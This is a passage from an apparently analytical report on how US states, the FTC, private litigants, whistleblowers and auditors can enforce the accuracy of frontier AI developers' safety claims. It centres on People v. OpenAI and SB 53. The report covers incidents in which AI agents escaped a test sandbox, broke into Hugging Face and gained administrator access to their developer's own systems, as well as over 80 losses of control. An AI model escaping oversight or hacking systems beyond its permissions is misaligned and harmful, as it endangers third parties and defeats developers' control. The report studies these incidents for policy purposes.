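Even a well-written duty of accuracy needs someone to gather evidence and take the developer to court. In the United States, state attorneys general mostly do this, alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing dangerous models carelessly and misleading the public about its safeguards. The two claims on the first page of his complaint rest on California's general business law and the much older law of public nuisance, not on SB 53.

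### What a state attorney general can do

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no right to inspect a developer's records, but California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena testimony and documents, such as test logs, during an investigation and before suing anyone. To use this power, the office must already suspect something and know what to ask for. If a company refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading or incomplete answer.

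An attorney general with enough evidence can file a civil suit seeking penalties, repayment to people who lost money, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. SB 53 provides only for penalties. A judge who can grant an injunction could order a developer to correct a system card or keep its test logs, and could punish disobedience as contempt of court. Many such suits end in a settlement that a judge approves as a binding order.

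In California, the state usually seeks an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other statute, but it can be unfair without breaking another law. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. The law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, although a judge considers wilfulness when setting the penalty.

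The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the state would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. In 2020 a California judge counted far more, about 275,000, after finding that Johnson & Johnson had marketed pelvic mesh implants misleadingly. He imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law and its companion statute on false advertising. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total in 2022. The judge could count so many violations because the company had distributed large numbers of misleading leaflets and other materials. It is much less clear how a court would count violations for one system card that a million people could have read.

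### What the FTC can do

The FTC polices deceptive and unfair business practices nationally. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, and they can end without a lawsuit.

In such a probe, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. It can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of anything. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about how their companion chatbots affect children. The FTC could use a similar order to ask every frontier developer for the evidence behind its published safety claims. No official in California has a comparable routine power.

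The FTC's remedies are weaker than its powers to investigate. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. It can also seek fines if a company knowingly engages in a practice after the agency has formally notified it that the practice is deceptive. The notice on unsupported product claims serves this purpose. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of recovering money for consumers.

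One small case shows how the agency handles a wrong figure about AI. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. In a 2025 settlement, the company paid no fine but agreed to stop making such claims without evidence, keep the evidence behind any future claims and email its customers about the case. The order achieved roughly what a good correction rule would, but testers could check Workado's tool because it was on sale. Most claims about the dangers of an unreleased model can be checked only against the developer's own records.

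The FTC's priorities also change. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

| Legal route | What the authority must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | A large developer failed to publish a document or report an incident, made a forbidden statement, or broke its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
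| **Unfair Competition Law** | A practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Injunction, restitution, up to $2,500 per violation |
| **Public nuisance** | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An order to end the nuisance |
| **FTC Act** | A material claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or a practice was unfair | An order, and usually fines only for later violations |

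### The first allegation under SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, meant to stop it from deceiving its developers or acting against their instructions. OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

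OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and had relied on indirect ones.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit or penalty over the allegation has become public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office found no breach, thought the case too weak, or never investigated.

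OpenAI's reply raises a problem for any law that holds companies to their own promises, because the company that wrote a promise also offers the most authoritative account of what it meant. A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the published text, since that was all the public had. SB 53's good-faith exception would not help OpenAI here, because it covers statements and not a failure to follow the framework. But a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule that it did not have to adopt, which would give developers a reason to write unclear rules.

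Unlike most disputes about safety reports, this one did not require a leak, because the Midas Project could compare the framework with the system card, and both were public. Alleging that a developer's test results were wrong would have been much harder.

### An incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

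OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, but SB 53's incident rule did not require it to. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack killed or injured no one. The attack also fell far short of the harm that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. The closest category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, but that category requires evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception.

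Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any critical failure of their controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. An attack on another company by escaped agents looks like such a failure, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much it increased the risk.

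On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, which it had opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

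OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. It covered conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" means that a near miss would count. But the definition might not cover an agent that hijacked another company's computers without touching confidential information, and it would not cover one that attacked its own developer's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. The definition also would not cover a false report to the Philadelphia police, one of the incidents that campaigners cite in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against several developers.

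A wider definition of an incident would mainly inform officials. California will publish only anonymised totals, so the public could not compare an incident report with the company's claims about its safeguards.

### *People v. OpenAI*: the claims

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. On 30 September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving its models. He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page filing names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first lawsuit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The state still has to prove all of its allegations.

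The public-nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI tested its models. The state argues that the harm from unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh its value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. To win this claim, Bonta does not need to show that OpenAI said anything false. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied nuisance law to a dangerous product, holding companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

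Lead paint had poisoned children across the state, while the known damage at Hugging Face was limited. The company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Bonta's nuisance claim therefore depends heavily on other incidents and on the risk of worse ones. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a private company violates that company's rights, not a right shared by the whole public.

The Unfair Competition Law claim matters more for the accuracy of safety reports, because part of it concerns what OpenAI told people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with several assurances that Bonta calls misleading. In his account, OpenAI told the public that:

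- it conducted experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes (isolated test environments) were strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage
- it used appropriate safeguards throughout development

But Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

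These assurances differ in how easily a court can test them. "Appropriate" is a judgement, and OpenAI can say it honestly thought its safeguards met that standard. "Constant oversight" is close to a factual claim, which monitoring records could disprove. OpenAI has already helped the state here by saying it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But the phrases in the list are Bonta's summaries, and the court will look at OpenAI's original wording, where a qualification such as "designed to" could mean that OpenAI described its intentions rather than promised results.

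The state also has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger, but OpenAI could use them to argue that no reasonable reader thought its testing was free of risk.

### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to the Attorney General's office that there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

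IBTimes UK explains that the larger figure, at least 80, counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some reports, such as Mint's, make it sound worse by calling these cyber incidents. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company might each count once. Without a definition of what counts and a list of the cases, nobody can say how serious the undisclosed ones were.

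Even so, a gap of more than fifty incidents is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Mint reports, citing Reuters. The gap could partly reflect cases that OpenAI was still reviewing, or incidents that it had told the state about but planned to publish later.

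OpenAI's silence about the other incidents is not automatically deceptive. SB 53 does not require developers to publish every loss of control, and the Unfair Competition Law does not list required disclosures. The state has a stronger argument if OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a complete count, or if it reassured people about its monitoring while knowing about the others.

### The complaint of stonewalling

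A public authority's request brought the larger figure to light, which is some evidence that subpoenas work, though Bonta says they did not work well. He alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that his office told the newspaper the company had not answered its detailed questions.

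*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) leads with the accusation of obstruction, but obstruction is not one of the two legal claims. Bonta uses it to explain why the full extent of the problem is unknown. No judge has decided whether OpenAI's answers were inadequate. Bonta sued 47 days after the September subpoena, which is a short time for a large company to produce and review years of technical records. But the complaint refers to more than one subpoena, so OpenAI may have had longer to answer some of the questions.

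Suing gives the state a stronger way to get the records. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. If the case continues that far, OpenAI's monitoring logs, internal warnings and drafts of public statements could become evidence. If the case settles early, the public may never see them unless the settlement requires OpenAI to publish them.

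### What the state could win

Bonta wants court orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading assurance. Either way, the injunction is probably the more important remedy. It could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models that a judge could enforce for years. An order to correct specific claims and keep the evidence for future ones, as in the FTC's settlement with Workado, would do the most to strengthen a duty of accuracy.

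The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on nuisance, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 by treating a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles the violation that SB 53 penalises most directly, a failure to follow a published framework. It would amount to that violation only if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

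Bonta may have had good reasons to lead with the older laws. Under SB 53, he would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned either catastrophic risk as the statute defines it or OpenAI's compliance with its own framework. He would also have had to overcome the good-faith exception, and he could have won a penalty but no injunction. His office had also investigated an incident that fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. His choice therefore more likely reflects that the Unfair Competition Law is easier to use, and is only weak evidence that OpenAI complied with SB 53. He could also ask to amend the complaint if the records reveal a clearer violation.

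At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June under its consumer-protection statute and several other laws. The Florida Attorney General first had to determine that the case served the public interest. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases concern what ChatGPT tells its users and what OpenAI promised about the chatbot. They show that a state without a frontier AI law can still sue over a developer's safety claims.

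### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* carries the same statement.

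Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes in the summer, so OpenAI is right that the problem is not unique to it. That is a reason to investigate the other companies too, but it is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people. The improvements since July are relevant to whether the court still needs to issue an injunction, but they don't change what OpenAI said before the attack. The published reports are a better answer to the charge of secrecy, although they don't explain the gap between 27 and 80.

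No court had ruled on either claim by 22 November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter covered by Reuters (*California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*).

### A publication duty that regulators barely enforced

The AI laws are too new to show what happens when authorities rarely enforce a duty to publish, but American clinical trials offer a longer record. A 2007 statute requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post a summary of the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial's main measurements. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

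DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at some point for 64%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and similar sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few.

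The offenders were easy to find. DeVito and colleagues worked from the public register, and their research group ran a website that listed overdue trials and the fines the government could have collected. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the statute. The recipient, Acceleron Pharma, then submitted its results. By early 2025 the FDA had sent only a few such notices and had levied no fines.

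The maximum fine is $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, but the daily fine starts only if a sponsor still has not complied 30 days after the FDA notifies it. Waiting for a notice therefore costs a sponsor almost nothing, because it can avoid the daily fine by posting the results within those 30 days. A sponsor that never receives a notice never owes the daily fine, however late it is.

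Frontier developers may comply better than clinical trial sponsors did, because there are few of them, journalists watch each major release, and the companies resemble the large commercial sponsors that reported most reliably. But missing trial results were easy to prove, since anyone could see that a page was empty. A misleading safety report is harder to detect, and proving that it is misleading takes an attorney general far more time and money.

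New York and Illinois have daily fines for developers that fail to register. They could apply the same fines to overdue safety reports, counting from the day the report was due instead of the day an official complained.

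## Can users, investors, campaigners or employees enforce these duties?

Only an Attorney General can seek the penalties that California, New York and Illinois set for a misleading safety report. But private parties can still use other laws, which all three states left in place. Users and campaigners can try California's Unfair Competition Law, shareholders can sue under securities law, and employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a problem. Each of these laws requires a particular kind of harm, such as a wasted payment, a fall in a share price or a lost job.

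### What the campaigners want

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, the nonprofits make a single claim under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did.

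Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits want the court to treat as unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

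The nonprofits also argue that the companies violate three Californian public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The policy on frontier AI presumably comes from SB 53. If so, the nonprofits are basing part of a private claim on a law whose penalties only the Attorney General can seek.

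The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had when the nonprofits sued. The other would stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable models. Neither order would require a company to correct a safety report, but if the nonprofits have the right to sue, another group could use the same law against a misleading system card.

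A judge would struggle to enforce a limit on capability. Capability estimates can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a model exceeded the limit. Florida's Attorney General has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would be easier to supervise than a capability limit. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

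The nonprofits' case relies more on the companies' warnings being true than on showing that the companies lied, so they would have had less evidence if the companies had said less about the dangers. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote a document that Anthropic had filed with the US securities regulator only two days earlier.

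Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, Hindustan Times reported. None of the companies had filed a response in court by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny. They will probably argue that the nonprofits lost no money, that a risk of future harm is not a nuisance, and that legislators should decide how fast AI develops.

### Have the campaigners lost money?

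Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to address potential harms from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

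California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside the insurer's network. The court held that staff time spent this way can count as lost money if the organisation already had a genuine mission, the practice threatens that mission, and the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit.

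This ruling gives the nonprofits a reasonable chance. A group that moved staff from other programmes to deal with break-ins by AI agents would fit the precedent well. The Alliance for Secure AI may have a harder time, because the companies can argue that it exists to work on AI risks and would have spent the money anyway. The nonprofits must also show that the companies' conduct caused their losses, but much of what they want to stop concerns models nobody has built yet.

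Federal courts are stricter. The D.C. Circuit, for example, refused to count the money the 9/11 group had spent on its own study.

### Users who paid for a model

Paying customers can show lost money more easily. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let shoppers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", even though the locks worked, because the shoppers said they would not have bought them otherwise. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical university that chose a model partly because of a false 3% figure could sue if it paid for the model and could show that it relied on the figure. Few individual subscribers could show reliance, since hardly any read a system card before signing up.

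A customer might also be able to base a claim on SB 53 itself. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court let customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law over breaches of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let private parties enforce it. The court stressed that Congress had left consistent state laws in force. SB 53 also preserves other remedies, which helps the customer, but no court has decided whether private parties can base such a claim on it.

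Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can ask for their money back and for an injunction, which could require the developer to correct the 3% figure. They cannot collect civil penalties or damages.

Many technology companies' contracts forbid class actions and require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's Supreme Court limited such terms, holding that a company cannot make customers entirely give up the right to seek an injunction that protects the public.

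### How a share sale changes a safety claim

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its statement, an S-1, in October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages concern risks. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to start trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

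Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also said deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement calls, and that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. In the amended version of 10 November, which the nonprofits quote, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

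A false safety claim carries more legal risk in a registration statement than in a system card, because people who bought shares in the offering can sue over it under Section 11 of the Securities Act without proving intent. They can also sue the directors and the banks that handled the sale, who have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care.

If the hypothetical developer repeated in its S-1 that outside experts found "no meaningful help" with biological weapons, investors could sue over that statement, and the company could not use SB 53's good-faith exception. Under *Omnicare*, it would have more protection if it had expressed a sincere opinion.

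Once a company's shares are trading, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud, to challenge its annual reports and other public statements. They must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The rule can also apply to a system card. In *Carter-Wallace* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a drug company's advertisements in medical journals could support a securities claim because market analysts might use technical details about a new drug. Analysts have similar reasons to read a system card.

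A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when, according to shareholders, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. A developer that says its agents "could" break into other companies' systems, when they have already done so, risks a similar suit unless it also discloses the break-ins. Anthropic had publicly disclosed three break-ins in July, which would make such a claim against it harder to win.

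Investors must show a financial loss to recover damages, though. If the share price does not fall when the truth about the fourth biological-weapons exercise comes out, they have nothing to recover. Securities law therefore discourages false safety claims only when the truth would lower the share price.

Shareholders also have trouble getting evidence. In federal court, they normally can't demand internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they have to write it from public information, leaks and interviews with former employees. Shareholders in Delaware companies, including Anthropic, can ask to inspect some records without suing over a false statement, but since 2025 that right has mostly covered board minutes and other formal papers, which are unlikely to include test logs.

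### Statements too vague to rely on

Companies often defeat investors' lawsuits by arguing that a statement was puffery, meaning that it was too general for any reasonable investor to rely on. The health insurer Cigna did so in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). It had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules on government health insurance, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. In 2016 regulators found serious compliance failures and stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its shares fell. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' case because the statements were too generic to assure anyone that Cigna was actually complying.

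Massey Energy, a coal company, had made a more specific claim to investors, that its accident rate was better than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders alleged that the reported rates were false. A federal judge let their case go ahead in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

A developer therefore faces little risk from shareholders for writing "we are committed to safe AI", but much more for publishing a false 3% figure. Like a general ban on misleading statements, this encourages companies to write vaguely. Anthropic's long list of warnings also protects it, because investors will struggle to claim that nobody told them about the danger.

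The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing nevertheless downplays the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. That criticism alone could not support a lawsuit. A shareholder would have to identify a false statement, or a missing fact that made the rest misleading.

### Employees who have seen the evidence

An employee who has seen a developer's test log can tell the Attorney General's office that the fourth exercise took place, which can then subpoena the right document.

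Research on corporate fraud suggests that disclosures by employees matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers of any size may not punish these employees for reporting, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

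Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and brief the company's officers and directors every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a safety report can sue, ask for an early injunction and recover lawyers' fees after winning. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This right to sue protects the employee's job, and a court can uphold it without deciding whether the safety report was accurate.

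SB 53's definition leaves out most of a company's staff, probably including a press officer who notices that a launch announcement contradicts the system card. California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. Neither law protects employees who go to a journalist. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have applied to the AI Act since August 2026, sometimes allow employees to go public if the authorities do not act in time.

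California offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so an employee of a listed developer may gain more by reporting a misleading safety claim as securities fraud. Dyck and his co-authors found some evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often entitles whistleblowers to a share of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

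### Should more people be able to sue?

The best argument for private enforcement is that public authorities often do nothing, as when clinical trial results are overdue. Their priorities can also change with a new government, as the FTC's did in the Rytr case.

Several American environmental statutes let private citizens sue polluters. Citizens must first notify the government, which can stop the suit by pursuing the case adequately itself (Fortune, 2026). Justice Antonin Scalia objected that these suits hand private citizens "the function of enforcing the law". His objection concerned the federal government's constitutional powers, so it has less force against a state law. It still raises a practical problem, because private plaintiffs choose cases that suit them and don't have to consider the public interest as a whole.

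Their aims can also conflict. The four nonprofits want a court to freeze AI development, while a separate private lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow it down, according to Bot Mutiny.

Lawsuits that are too easy to bring can be abused, as happened in California. In 2002 and 2003, a small law firm used the state's Unfair Competition Law to sue large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Such cases helped persuade voters to pass Proposition 64.

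Another Californian law, Proposition 65 of 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or birth defects. Private groups can sue after 60 days' notice and keep a quarter of any penalty. Their lawsuits have pushed manufacturers to reduce the lead in some products. But most of the settlement money has often gone to lawyers' fees. Many businesses also post warnings they may not need, because a sign is cheaper than a lawsuit. AI developers under similar pressure could write "we could not rule out uplift" in every report, whatever their tests had found.

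A narrower right to sue would avoid much of this. Legislators could let private groups sue only when a developer has failed to publish a required document or figure and still has not done so 60 days after receiving notice. The groups would need no confidential evidence, and the developer could end the dispute by publishing what was missing. Any penalty could go to the state so that nobody profits from finding trivial breaches. The Attorney General, who can subpoena the test records before deciding whether to sue, would still handle disputes about whether a published claim is misleading.

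## Can outside auditors make published reports reliable?

An outside auditor could read a developer's test records every year, whereas an attorney general usually sees them only after someone has raised a suspicion. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, California has passed two laws on who may carry them out, and in September 2026 six technology companies promised the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators. All of these arrangements let a company choose its own auditor. An experiment with pollution audits in India suggests that this could make the results much less reliable.

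### What an auditor can check

An auditor can ask four questions about a safety report, and they call for different kinds of access.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Did the developer run the tests as described?** | Test plans, dates, the exact model version and safeguards, interviews with the testers | Whether the tests were any good |
| **Do the published results match the records?** | Complete logs, scoring code, outside evaluators' reports | Whether the scores mean what the developer claims |
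| **Did the developer follow its framework?** | Every version of the framework, records of release decisions and exceptions, access to staff | Whether the framework was strict enough |
| **Is the risk judgement sound?** | The model itself, with and without safeguards, and the time and computing power for new experiments | Competent experts may still disagree |

If the hypothetical developer published 3% instead of 30%, an auditor would find the error by counting the answers in the log. The auditor could also read the outside experts' report and disprove the claim that they found "no meaningful help."

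An auditor who sees only documents the developer has prepared won't learn about a test the developer left out. To find such a test, the auditor has to search the developer's systems, or compare the list of tests with bills for computing time and payments to outside laboratories.

Judging whether a risk is really low is closer to research than to auditing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot learn by questioning a model. Apollo has an interest in this view because it does this kind of evaluation itself, but the attack does support the argument, since the agents were still in testing when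 they escaped.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by a firm the developer hires

New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must report whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and reports. That section bans materially false or misleading statements, so on a plain reading the auditor has to consider accuracy as well as paperwork. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a different section.

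The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But every auditor knows that the developer can hire someone else the following year if it dislikes a critical report.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and forbid notes and copies. Under those conditions, an auditor would struggle to rescore thousands of answers or to show later how it reached its conclusion. The Act does not expressly give the auditor access to the models, so these audits are better suited to checking records than to judging risk.

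Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that legislators expected officials to hold one occasionally. But the developer has no routine duty to give officials the unredacted report. It only has to keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

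The Act penalises a developer that skips the audit, but not an auditor that signs a false report. A developer that has misled the public might even cite a favourable audit as evidence that its statement was reasonable, and so claim the good-faith exception.

The audits may also come late, because the Act gives no deadline for finishing them. By the time an auditor checks a system card, the developer may have replaced the model it describes.

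### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited

California's Governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

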